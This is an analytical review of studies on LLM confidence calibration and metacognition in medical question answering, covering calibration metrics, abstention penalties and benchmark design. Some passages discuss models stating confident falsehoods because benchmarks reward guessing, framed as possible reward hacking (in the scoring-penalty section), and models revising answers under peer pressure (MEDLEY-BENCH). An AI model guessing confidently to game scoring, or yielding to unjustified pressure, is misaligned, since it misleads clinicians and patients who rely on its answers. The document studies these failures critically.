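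Testoni and Calixto tried to estimate confidence with less computation by using the reasoning that some models write before answering. They counted the words, the questions the model asked itself and the uses of "Wait", then trained a simple formula to predict correctness from these counts. The formula needed only one answer per question and achieved an AUROC of 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B. Its ECE was only 0.014, but comparing this with the other methods is unfair because only the formula was trained on questions marked right or wrong. It also requires the reasoning text, which is not available for the OpenAI models they tested.

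In Testoni and Calixto's tests, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, surprisingly had the best AUROC, although it was among the least accurate and the worst calibrated. Many of its errors may have been guesses that changed from one attempt to the next, which would make them easy to detect. A stronger model's errors may more often be fixed misconceptions that it repeats. The higher AUROC doesn't make the small model safer, because it still made far more errors. The ranking is also fragile, since Llama-3.2-3B dropped to third when Testoni and Calixto increased the randomness of the answers.

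Speech and language pathology should probably be left out of any comparison between specialties. Every model scored between 27% and 35% on it, barely better than guessing among four options. GPT-4.1, which the researchers tested separately, scored 31% there and at least 87% in every other specialty. A faulty answer key seems more likely than a gap in knowledge shared by every model. GPT-4.1's calibration figures for this specialty can't be right either. The average of its ECE and Brier score is reported as 0.016, with an AUROC of 0.50. An AUROC of 0.50 means that its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. With an accuracy of 31%, such a model gets its lowest possible average by always giving a confidence of 0.31, and that average is still 0.11.

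In an earlier study, *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) used repeated answers to argue that models were overconfident. They wrote 100 questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient on blood thinners seems likely to have a brain bleed but has no brain. The best models of late 2024 were right about half the time, compared with 66% for five physicians. Across 15 runs, the models' answers agreed with one another much more than their accuracy justified.

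The method may have exaggerated this overconfidence. Kim and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero where they could, and changed only the patient's age, by up to ten days, between runs. A model will give nearly the same answer each time under these conditions, even if it assigns another answer almost the same probability. The questions were also designed to produce systematic mistakes, which repeated runs can't reveal. The result is best read as a warning about using agreement between runs to measure confidence, and is weak evidence about current models.

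### Whether to ask before or after the answer

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compares asking for confidence before and after answering, using GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on trivia, mathematics and logic puzzles. Asking afterwards usually worked better. On mathematics, it raised Claude's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.79 and lowered its ECE from 0.19 to 0.11. On trivia, where there is little to work out, the difference was small for both models. No medical study covered here makes this comparison.

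Claude got worse on the logic puzzles, where its ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.47 and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Kale suggests that a long chain of reasoning can create false certainty.

The experiment also limited answers to 450 tokens, which may be too few for a difficult proof or puzzle. A model that predicted success without knowing about the limit could have failed because its answer was cut off. When asked afterwards, it could see the incomplete answer, so some of the advantage of asking afterwards may come from the limit. For short diagnostic notes, a designer could easily collect confidence both before and after the answer and check whether asking afterwards still helps.

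### Warning a model that facts may be missing

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested whether models become less confident when told that information may be missing. They gave five models 500 MedMCQA questions with no warning and with three increasingly strong warnings. In the strongest, they told the model that the information "may be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis" and that it should answer cautiously if uncertain. The questions did not change. The table shows percentages without a warning and with the strongest warning.

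| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8 → 83.6 | 80.9 → 79.8 | 3.4 → 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 → 80.4 | 90.9 → 89.5 | 18.0 → 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6 → 68.2 | 90.1 → 86.0 | 24.8 → 16.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0 → 75.0 | 90.8 → 89.5 | 22.2 → 21.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8 → 49.6 | 98.7 → 97.1 | 49.8 → 49.2 |

GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, by about 2 points without a warning and 4 with the strongest warning. The other models were all overconfident. Mistral-7B was the worst, with almost 99% confidence and 50% accuracy, so it was confident in nearly every error it made.

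The ECE values in the paper are less reliable. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but 10 of the 20 values for this experiment fall below that gap, by up to 0.012. These errors are too small to affect the overall pattern of results.

The warning removed no facts and accuracy stayed about the same, so it isn't clear that confidence should have fallen. A calibrated model's confidence should follow its accuracy, and so should also have stayed about the same. Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models fail to take in signals of uncertainty, because confidence hardly fell. If GPT-5's confidence had fallen to 60%, they might have called it more aware of uncertainty, but it would have been underconfident by more than 20 points.

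The overconfident models should have been less confident even before the warning. Lower confidence after the warning would have improved their calibration, but it would not have shown that they had detected a missing fact, because no fact was missing.

In a clinic, a warning that information is missing can be real evidence. If a doctor adds to the anaemic woman's note that some blood results have not come back, a model's answer should take into account whether those results could change it. Relying on a similar warning in an exam prompt might also be reasonable. But a test of whether the model responds appropriately has to include both true and false warnings.

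A better experiment would vary the warning and the facts separately. The anaemia question would then have four versions, with and without the ferritin result and with and without the warning. Confidence in iron deficiency should fall when the ferritin result is missing. If it falls just as much when the result is present and only the warning has been added, the model is responding to the wording. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) varied the evidence and found lower confidence when clinical information was actually missing. Changing how the prompt presented the options also lowered confidence by about 3 points, which is as large as most of the warnings' effects.

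### What confidence means when a model abstains

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also used answer removal on the 500 questions. Their abstention option was "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which is false for any complete question. Abstention rates ranged from 16% for Llama-3-8B to 38% for GPT-4o, and GPT-5 abstained on only 19%.

GPT-5's confidence was more informative than its abstention rate. Its average confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69% on the altered ones, while GPT-4o's fell from 91% to 86% and Llama-3-8B's rose from 91% to 97%. GPT-5 chose a wrong option more often than GPT-4o did, but it made confident errors on only 19% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. Measuring only abstention would have made GPT-4o look safer and would not have shown that GPT-5 responded much more to a real change in the question than to the warnings.

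In this study, stated confidence and token probability differed greatly for some models. Llama-3-8B stated an average confidence of 97%, but the average token probability of its chosen option was only 28%. The most probable of four options must have at least 25%, so by this measure the model was almost guessing, though a value that low could also mean that the researchers read the probabilities at the wrong point in the output. Mistral-7B stated almost 100% and had a token probability of 66%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two measures were within about 4 percentage points of each other.

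On the altered questions, GPT-5's average confidence was 0.50 higher than its accuracy, but its ECE was 0.60. Unless this is another calculation error, some of its low-confidence answers must have been right more often than their confidence implied. Only abstentions counted as right, so GPT-5 probably reported low confidence in some of its abstentions.

When a model abstains with a confidence of 0.2, the number may reasonably express low confidence about which treatment is right, but the scorer treats it as a 20% chance that abstaining was correct. The prompt should therefore define confidence for abstentions too, for example as the probability that the selected option, including "insufficient information", is correct. If designers also want the model's confidence in its best diagnosis, they should ask for that separately.

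## Testing whether confidence shows metacognition

A model can be perfectly calibrated without monitoring its answers, as in the earlier example of a constant confidence of 0.7. It may have learned only that certain kinds of questions are hard. Its confidence shows metacognition only if it tracks whether the specific answer the model gave is likely to be right.

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, give an example of good calibration that needs no such tracking. For nine weeks, they asked ChatGPT-3.5 to predict the winners of American football games and estimate how many of its predictions would be right. It estimated 67.1% on average and got 66.4% right. Its weekly estimates were off by an average of 9.4 percentage points, compared with 15.7 for human forecasters. But the estimates hardly changed from week to week (standard deviation 2.2 points), so a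 fixed estimate of 67% would have been about as accurate.

### Signs of monitoring and their rival explanations

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of cue that people use to judge their own answers. Intrinsic cues concern the task, such as how hard a question looks. Extrinsic cues concern the conditions, such as where an item came in a list. Mnemonic cues come from the experience of answering, such as how easily a fact came to mind. Cash and colleagues argue that chatbots can almost certainly use intrinsic cues, which they can learn from patterns in their training text, but not mnemonic cues, which depend on feelings.

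The claim about mnemonic cues may be too strong. A model computes token probabilities while it answers, and these could serve a similar function to these cues without any feeling. Experiments can test whether they do, if they check each possible sign of monitoring against simpler explanations.

| Possible sign of monitoring | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches accuracy on average | The model has learned how often it gets such questions right | Look for differences within one type of question |
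| Confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones | Most of the right answers are to easy questions | Compare several answers to the same question |
| Confidence falls when a fact is missing | The note is shorter | Remove a less important fact of the same length |
| Confidence follows the model's success rate as the facts change | Medical knowledge is enough to tell which facts settle a diagnosis | Ask another model to predict the same success rates |
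| The model revises its answer on review | The request for a review prompts the revision | Count how often it revises right answers |
| A classifier can read confidence from the model's internal states | The classifier responds to the wording of the text | Train a second classifier on the text alone |

Another check uses the folded X-pattern, which *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues, 2026) includes in its comparison of GPT-4 with people. As questions get easier, confidence should rise for right answers and fall for wrong ones, since someone who gets an easy question wrong probably had little basis for their answer. If a model's confidence depended only on difficulty, it would rise for both.

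More broadly, they found that GPT-4's confidence barely followed its accuracy. They asked 87 volunteers 60 questions about Japan, and put the same questions to GPT-4 87 times. From two-option questions to open-ended ones, the volunteers' accuracy fell from 73% to 52% and their confidence from 72% to 56%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87% to 78%, but its confidence fell only from 95% to 93%. This is good evidence that GPT-4, a model from 2023, adjusted its confidence too little. It is weaker evidence that the volunteers monitored their answers, because they could have lowered their confidence just because they knew open-ended questions are harder.

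### What AUROC2 and meta-d′ control for

AUROC2 is the AUROC of confidence described earlier. The "2" stands for a second-order judgement, which is a judgement about an answer rather than the patient. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) recommend it over simple correlations because a general tendency towards high or low confidence doesn't affect it.

AUROC2 does not control for the difficulty of the questions. Suppose a model can tell easy questions from hard ones but knows nothing about its individual answers:

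| Questions | Right | Wrong | Confidence in every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 95 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 100 hard | 40 | 60 | 0.40 |

This model has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC2 of 0.81, but its AUROC2 is 0.5, no better than chance, on the easy questions alone or the hard ones alone. A high AUROC2 on a mixed set of questions therefore shows useful discrimination but doesn't show monitoring. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) rightly describes a set of five confidence tests as "not a validated metacognition scale".

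AUROC2 also tends to change with accuracy, so a difference between two models may reflect how well they answer rather than how well they judge their answers. Comparisons between specialties have the same weakness. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* warns that uncontrolled differences in performance can create spurious links between people's metacognition scores in different domains.

Meta-d′ corrects for accuracy in tasks with two possible answers. Suppose a model has to say whether each of many anaemic women lacks iron. Its ability to tell the two groups apart is

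*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of iron-deficient women it calls deficient, *F* is the share of the other women it calls deficient, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If *H* is 0.84 and *F* is 0.16, *d*′ is about 2.

If a model with a *d*′ of 2 used all of its evidence to set its confidence, its confidence would separate its right and wrong answers to a predictable degree. If the actual separation is weaker, the analyst calculates the lower *d*′ that would produce it, called meta-*d*′. A meta-*d*′ of 1.4 gives a meta-*d*′/*d*′ ratio of 0.7, which Fleming and Lau interpret as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the confidence rating.

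| Measure | Controls for a general tendency to high or low confidence | Controls for accuracy | Controls for a mix of easy and hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | No | No | No |
| AUROC2 | Yes | No | No |
| Meta-d′/*d*′ | Yes | Yes, with two possible answers | No |

Fleming and Lau's discussion assumes that difficulty is roughly constant, which is rarely true of a set of medical questions. Open-ended questions are also a problem for meta-d′ because, as *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains, they involve no two-way decision from which to calculate *d*′. An earlier version of the paper applied the method to trivia questions anyway, which pushed the ratio close to 1 whatever the model did.

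The current version instead measures how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. For four small open models, this reduction ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 as a share of the original uncertainty. It ranked the models in the same order as AUROC2, so the simpler measure would have been enough to rank them. Cacioli also withdrew a claim that more accurate models had less informative confidence, after discovering that the automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's.

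For short clinical notes, a test designer could use meta-d′ with yes-or-no questions of similar difficulty, such as whether each woman lacks iron. Meta-d′ is unsuitable for open-ended requests for a diagnosis.

### Showing one case with different facts

Another way to control for difficulty is to compare a model's performance on different versions of the same case. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie show a model different subsets of a case's facts. They sample ten answers for each subset and use the share that are right as the model's success rate. They then test whether the model's confidence before answering follows that rate, a property they call evidence-state calibration.

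Testing whether confidence shows metacognition involves two requirements. A model's confidence should match its success rate on average, as in ordinary calibration. If new evidence raises the success rate by, for example, 0.4, confidence should also rise by 0.4.

Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time from the anaemia note alone and 90% of the time with the ferritin result added, but its confidence is 60% in both states. If every test case were like this, the model would pass an ordinary calibration check because its average confidence equals its average success rate, but its confidence would not help in deciding whether to order the ferritin test.

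The researchers show that the squared error for a case splits into two parts:

mean of (*c* − *p*)² = (*c̄* − *p̄*)² + mean of [(*c* − *p*) − (*c̄* − *p̄*)]²,

where *c* is the confidence in each state, *p* is the success rate, and the bars denote averages over the states of the case. The first term on the right is the error in the case average, here (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0. The other term is the error within the case. The confidence is 0.3 too high without the ferritin result and 0.3 too low with it, so this term is (0.3² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.09. A model with confidences of 0.4 and 1.0 would have the opposite profile. It would be 0.1 too high in both states, giving an error of 0.01 in the case average and none within the case.

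One of the researchers' real examples is a two-day-old boy who has green vomit and a swollen abdomen and has not passed his first stool. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray suggests a blockage, but only a biopsy confirms the cause. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B before and after training with their method, SuffiCE.

| Facts shown | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
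|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Before training, the mean squared error for this case was 0.255, of which 0.104 was within-case error. A constant confidence would have had a within-case error of 0.112, so the untrained model's confidence followed the evidence hardly better than a constant would. After training, the total error was 0.022 and the within-case error was 0.015. The trained model was still much too confident when it had only the history, but its confidence rose sharply only when the biopsy settled the diagnosis.

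### What SuffiCE changes

SuffiCE first prompts the model to judge whether it has enough information to answer correctly, replying "A" to answer now or "S" to seek more information. Confidence is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "S". Training then adjusts the model so that its confidence matches the success rate it achieved from the same facts. The model is never told which state it is in, so it has to judge from the content.

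The researchers tested three Qwen models and Kimi K2.6 on 60 emergency admissions from MIMIC (a database of hospital records), 63 cases derived from MedQA and 80 multi-step general-knowledge questions. They turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. SuffiCE lowered the Brier score (here the mean squared gap between confidence and success rate) by 20 to 60% and raised AUROC by up to 0.16. When the model answered only the half of the MedQA states with the highest confidence, it was right 74% of the time with SuffiCE and 65% without it.

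Other methods achieved some of these gains. The table compares them for Qwen3.5-9B. The change correlation measures how closely changes in confidence follow changes in success between states of the same case.

| Method | MedQA: Brier score | MedQA: change correlation | MIMIC: Brier score | MIMIC: change correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.268 | 0.37 | 0.124 | 0.25 |
| Rescaling the confidence | 0.134 | 0.51 | 0.110 | 0.25 |
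| Training on complete cases only | 0.131 | 0.55 | 0.130 | 0.25 |
| SuffiCE | 0.107 | 0.63 | 0.098 | 0.39 |

On MedQA, simple rescaling produced more than four-fifths of the improvement in the Brier score. It corrected the overall level of confidence but could not change how the states ranked by confidence. Training on varied evidence made a clearer difference on MIMIC, where neither alternative improved the change correlation.

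The general-knowledge questions provide the best control for the amount of evidence. Each question needs three supporting paragraphs, and the researchers replaced any missing ones with irrelevant paragraphs, so the number of paragraphs did not show how many were useful. On questions where each step depends on the one before, the model almost never succeeded without the final supporting paragraph. When it had only the other two, its success rate was 0.06, but its confidence before training was 0.71. Training with SuffiCE reduced that confidence to 0.16, so the trained confidence depended on the content of the evidence and not just the amount.

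Much of the error remains after training. The average Brier score was 0.092 on MIMIC and 0.111 on MedQA, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.3 between confidence and success rate. Estimating each success rate from only ten answers explains very little of the error, since confidence that matched the true success rate exactly would still score between 0.003 and 0.008. The change correlations on the clinical cases, from 0.39 to 0.63 across the four models, also leave most of the variation in success unexplained, though the small samples may account for more of it here.

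### Self-knowledge or a learned predictor

SuffiCE can't monitor an answer because it estimates confidence before the model gives one. If the model produces ten answers from the same facts and four are right, all ten have the same confidence. The method predicts how often the model will succeed, which is useful for deciding whether to order another test, but it can't identify which answers are wrong.

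Predicting success doesn't seem to require self-knowledge either. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict Kimi K2.6's success rates without showing it any of Kimi's answers. On all three datasets, its Brier scores were at least as good as those of a copy of Kimi trained to predict Kimi's success. The copy was better only at following changes in success on MIMIC, so any access it had to Kimi's internal states gave it no consistent advantage.

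The model also learns some things that are specific to the training cases. Training Qwen3.5-9B on MedQA raised its AUROC on MIMIC from 0.69 to 0.75 but worsened its Brier score from 0.124 to 0.167. The model had learned something general about which evidence matters, but its confidence was still calibrated to the harder MedQA cases. A hospital would have to recalibrate the method using data from its own patients.

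These results suggest that SuffiCE trains a good predictor of difficulty that accounts for which facts are present. They don't rule out self-knowledge, because Qwen3.8-27B may be a better predictor in general, which could hide an advantage Kimi has in judging itself. A better test would use cases where the two models' success rates differ widely and train each model to predict both sets of rates. If each model predicted its own successes better than the other model did, the most likely reason would be that each had access to information the other lacked.

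Testing whether a model monitors a particular answer requires a different experiment. A researcher could choose a question and evidence that the model answers correctly about half the time, sample 20 answers, ask for a confidence after each and calculate AUROC2 across them. Because the question and evidence would stay the same, differences in difficulty could not explain a score reliably above 0.5. A second model should also rate the same answers. If its ratings separated right from wrong answers just as well, ordinary medical knowledge would be enough to explain the result.

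### The dispute over MetaMedQA

MetaMedQA is a benchmark of 1,373 medical multiple-choice questions, some of which are unanswerable or have no correct option. Its creators argued that language models lack the metacognition needed for reliable medical reasoning. According to Yoshizawa and colleagues, MetaMedQA's creators found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often answered confidently when no option was correct, but did not compare the models with people.

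*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional*, a preprint from May 2026, disputes this conclusion. It reports results for a small older model and a much stronger one.

| Measure | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| AUROC2 | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
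| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The preprint argues that metacognition is a set of separate abilities, because gpt-5.5 has fairly good calibration and discrimination but still misses nearly half of the unanswerable questions. The results are compatible with that view but don't establish it. One model did better than the other on every measure, which would also happen if all the measures depended on a single ability and some tests were harder than others. Evidence for separate abilities would be one model doing better on one measure and another model doing better on a different one. Tahermazandarani and colleagues came closer to finding this. When they removed the correct option, GPT-4o abstained twice as often as GPT-5, but GPT-5's confidence fell more than twice as much as GPT-4o's.

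Much of gpt-5.5's improvement in calibration over gpt-4.1-nano comes from higher accuracy. Its Brier score of 0.112 is only a little better than the 0.128 that a model with the same 84.9% accuracy would get by always giving a confidence of 0.849. Its AUROC2 of 0.819 is a real improvement in discrimination, but the invented model that could only tell easy questions from hard ones scored almost the same.

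The confidence of gpt-5.5 clearly carries information about its errors, so the broad claim that language models lack metacognition is too strong if it means that their confidence carries no such information. But the reanalysis doesn't show that gpt-5.5 monitors its answers, because its confidence might reflect only the difficulty of the questions.

The missed questions are also poor evidence that metacognition is absent. A model can fail to recognize that the correct option is missing because it lacks the medical knowledge to reject the others, or because it has learned to always pick one. The error is dangerous in either case, but it doesn't show whether the model was tracking its own uncertainty.

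### Changing an answer under social pressure

Monitoring is useful only if it leads a model to correct its mistakes without abandoning sound conclusions. In *MEDLEY-BENCH*, Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026) tested how 35 models revise their beliefs on 130 ambiguous problems, some of them medical diagnoses. Each model first analysed a problem alone, then reviewed its analysis using a checklist, and finally revised it again after seeing the views of eight other models and a summary of their consensus. The change after the checklist measures self-revision, and the later change measures social influence.

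The checklist required each model to identify its least certain claim, the strongest argument against its most confident claim, and any contradictions. The five models checked revised 96% of their claims with this list, compared with 37% after a general request to review the analysis. A model that could identify its weak claims would leave the others alone, so revising almost everything isn't a sign of good monitoring. The benchmark can't show whether most revisions were improvements, because 100 of the 130 problems have no single right answer. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not measure metacognitive accuracy in the sense of meta-d′.

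Their headline finding is that larger models are better at evaluation (assessing the quality of reasoning) but not at control (adjusting their approach and resisting unjustified pressure). Their own results contradict this:

| Model | Evaluation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 |
| Gemma-3N (4B) | 16.7 | 9.8 |
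| Gemma-2 (9B) | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 69.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 72.9 | 80.1 |
| Gemma-4 (31B) | 62.3 | 69.7 |

In both families, control rises and falls with evaluation. The benchmark's scores for the four abilities are also closely correlated (0.79 to 0.94), so they may largely reflect one general quality, such as how well a model explains itself.

In a more informative follow-up experiment with 11 models, the researchers reversed the confidence figures in the consensus summary but left the other models' arguments unchanged. The scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed by only 0.2 points, while those of Mistral Small 3.1 and Qwen3-8B changed by 11.6 and 7.3 points. The last two apparently relied more on the confidence figures than on the arguments.

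A model could also remain stable because it ignores the other models altogether. To test for this, a designer could add a condition that keeps the confidence figures the same but reverses the arguments. In the anaemia case, a model should reconsider iron deficiency if one of the others points out a positive antibody test, but not merely because eight of them are 90% confident in coeliac disease.

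### Reading a signal from internal states

A model might also register uncertainty that it doesn't express. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) looked for a related signal, the strength of the research behind a medical claim. The study used 22 open models and 20,611 claims graded from high to very low support. For each model, a simple classifier learned to predict the grade from the model's internal activations while the model read the claim. The classifiers had a median AUROC of 0.72, but the models did no better than chance when asked to state the grades.

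The study's controls showed that the signal came largely from the wording of the claims, which is a simpler explanation than hidden knowledge. The signal did not carry over to other medical topics or grading systems. It was no stronger in larger models, and it was weakest in those trained to reason.

The comparison also favored the classifier over the stated grades. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of clinical trials, where the grade depended on how a trial's risk of bias ranked against the others in the collection. The classifier could learn from thousands of examples which wording went with which grade. A model given only a sentence about a trial's result had little basis for working out that ranking, so its failure to state the correct grade doesn't show that it had information it left out of its answer.

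The classifiers could still help flag weakly supported claims for a person to check, a task on which they had an AUROC of 0.69. But the strength of the evidence for a claim depends on medical research, not on whether the model's own answer is right. Kale's classifiers, which use internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct, are closer to a test of monitoring. They need the same control, a classifier given only the text of the question and answer. If that classifier did equally well, the activations would add nothing that an outside reader could not get from the text.

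## Checking penalties, graders and sample sizes

A test's ranking of models may depend more on the scoring rule, the graders or chance than on differences between the models. The test's designer can check for this before anyone relies on the ranking.

### How a penalty sets a threshold

A test can discourage guessing by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*k* for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than 0 only if

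*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

With *k* = 3, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 0.75. With *k* = 0, the score is ordinary accuracy, and even a wild guess loses no points.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that accuracy-only scoring helps explain why models state plausible falsehoods with confidence. In their example, two models differ only in that one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses, and the one that guesses scores higher. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers who want to top the leaderboards therefore have a reason to build models that guess.

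The preprint proposes adding penalties for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and stating the required confidence *t* in the prompt, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). It gives a penalty of 2 for a confidence of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A benchmark that used 2 would reward answering at any confidence above about 0.67, instead of the stated 0.75.

The argument shows that guessing is rewarded, but not how much of the guessing the incentive causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but do not separate them empirically. A training experiment in *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) comes closer to separating them. They trained a small model on logic puzzles several times, changing little except the penalty for wrong answers. Without a penalty, the model almost never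 abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With a penalty of 1, it was wrong less than 2% of the time and abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. They report a similar trade-off on medical exam questions.

Incentives during training therefore matter, at least for small models. Outsiders can't see how companies train large commercial models, so it is harder to tell whether leaderboards have had the same effect on them.

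### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Stating the penalty in the prompt is much less effective. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions came from MedQA and sets of mathematics and science problems. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. At a penalty of 100, a model that is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% averages −9.1 points per question, so it would score far better by abstaining.

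Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than 1 point, which suggests that the models responded to the option to abstain rather than the penalty for a mistake. The threshold still had little effect when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't fully explain the result.

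Larger models may do somewhat better. Moon describes a later case study by Kalai's group in which four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model's abstentions depend on the penalty for wrong answers. A designer can check this by asking the same questions at two penalties, such as 1 and 9. Abstention should rise with the penalty, and a model that declines a question at the lower penalty should not answer it at the higher one. On up to 40% of questions, some models in Moon's study either broke this rule or gave responses that would be consistent only if their confidence had changed between prompts.

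It also helps to collect a confidence for every answer and apply the threshold afterwards. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that this improved scores, so the confidence contained useful information that the models didn't use when deciding whether to answer. The confidence may need recalibrating first, and a correction learned on one set of questions can fail on another. When Moon tuned a correction on one trivia set and applied it to a second at a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than offering the models "I abstain" as an option.

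### Who should set the penalty

The choice of *k*, the number of points deducted for each wrong answer, can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right, while another answers 65 and gets 60 right. The first model leads by 60 points to 55 when *k* = 1, but trails by 20 to 45 when *k* = 3.

Kalai and colleagues would ideally base the penalty on real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the user. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds, provided the prompt states them. That is reasonable for a general benchmark, but the designer of a clinical test knows the application and can ask clinicians and patients how bad each error would be. The designer should set the penalties before seeing any results, and a company whose model is being ranked should have no say in them.

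A single penalty for all of medicine would be too crude. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest 100 for medical diagnosis, which makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of 0.99. That might suit a question about whether a patient with chest pain can safely go home. For the anaemic woman, wrongly naming iron deficiency might lead to needless tablets and delay finding the real cause, so a penalty of 2 or 3 seems more sensible. A penalty of 100 also makes the ranking unstable, because one mistake cancels 100 right answers.

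The prompt should state the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise each model has to assume one, and a cautious model may score worse only because it assumed a higher penalty than the designer intended. Stating the penalty doesn't guarantee good decisions, however. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of success.

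### What strategies that ignore the evidence would score

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A model that always abstained would never hallucinate, but it would be useless, so a good measure must not reward constant abstention.

The table shows four measures applied to a test in which only half of the cases are determinable. Under the table's generous assumption, every strategy that answers a determinable case gets it right. Any definite answer to an undeterminable case counts as wrong.

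| Strategy | Accuracy, no credit for abstaining | Accuracy, credit for justified abstention | Abstention on undeterminable cases | Average points, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| Never abstain | 50% | 50% | 0% | −1 |
| Abstain at random, half the time | 25% | 50% | 50% | −0.5 |
| Abstain only when justified | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |

Accuracy that gives no credit for abstaining is unsuitable for measuring whether a model recognises missing information, because a model that never abstains can score as well as one that abstains exactly when it should. The abstention rate on undeterminable cases is also unsuitable, because a model that always abstains gets full marks.

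Perfect judgement scores highest on the other two measures. But accuracy with credit for justified abstention depends on the mix of cases. If 90% of the cases were undeterminable, a model that always abstained would score 90%. Designers should therefore report accuracy separately for determinable and undeterminable cases.

Real models can easily score below 0 under the penalty rule. GPT-5.2's results on ClinDet-Bench with the plain prompt would average about −1 point per case on an evenly split test, and all 12 of Moon's models were also below 0 at the equivalent penalty. If the penalty reflects the real harm, a score below 0 means that a doctor would be better off without the model's answers, not that the rule is faulty. Including a row for "always abstain" in the results lets readers see this, because a ranking of the models alone would still put one of them first.

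### When experts disagree about the answer

There is little direct evidence on how well clinicians agree about which notes are insufficient. In the studies described so far, it is unclear whether the people who judged sufficiency were practising doctors, and the doctors who disagreed in HealthBench were grading replies rather than notes.

Designers should therefore have at least two clinicians label the notes independently, and report kappa as well as the percentage of agreement:

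kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two doctors who agree on 48 of 60 notes have an observed agreement of 80%. If each calls half of the notes insufficient, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.6. If each calls 54 of the 60 insufficient, chance alone would produce 82%, and kappa is about −0.1. In that second case, there is no note that both doctors call sufficient, even though they agree on 80% of the notes.

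Some of the disagreement may be about the penalty. Two doctors can both think the anaemic woman has a 70% chance of lacking iron, yet one would name the diagnosis at 60% and the other only at 90%. The designer can reveal this by giving the doctors the same penalty as the models and asking them for a probability. If their probabilities agree, the designer can settle the dispute by applying the threshold that the penalty implies.

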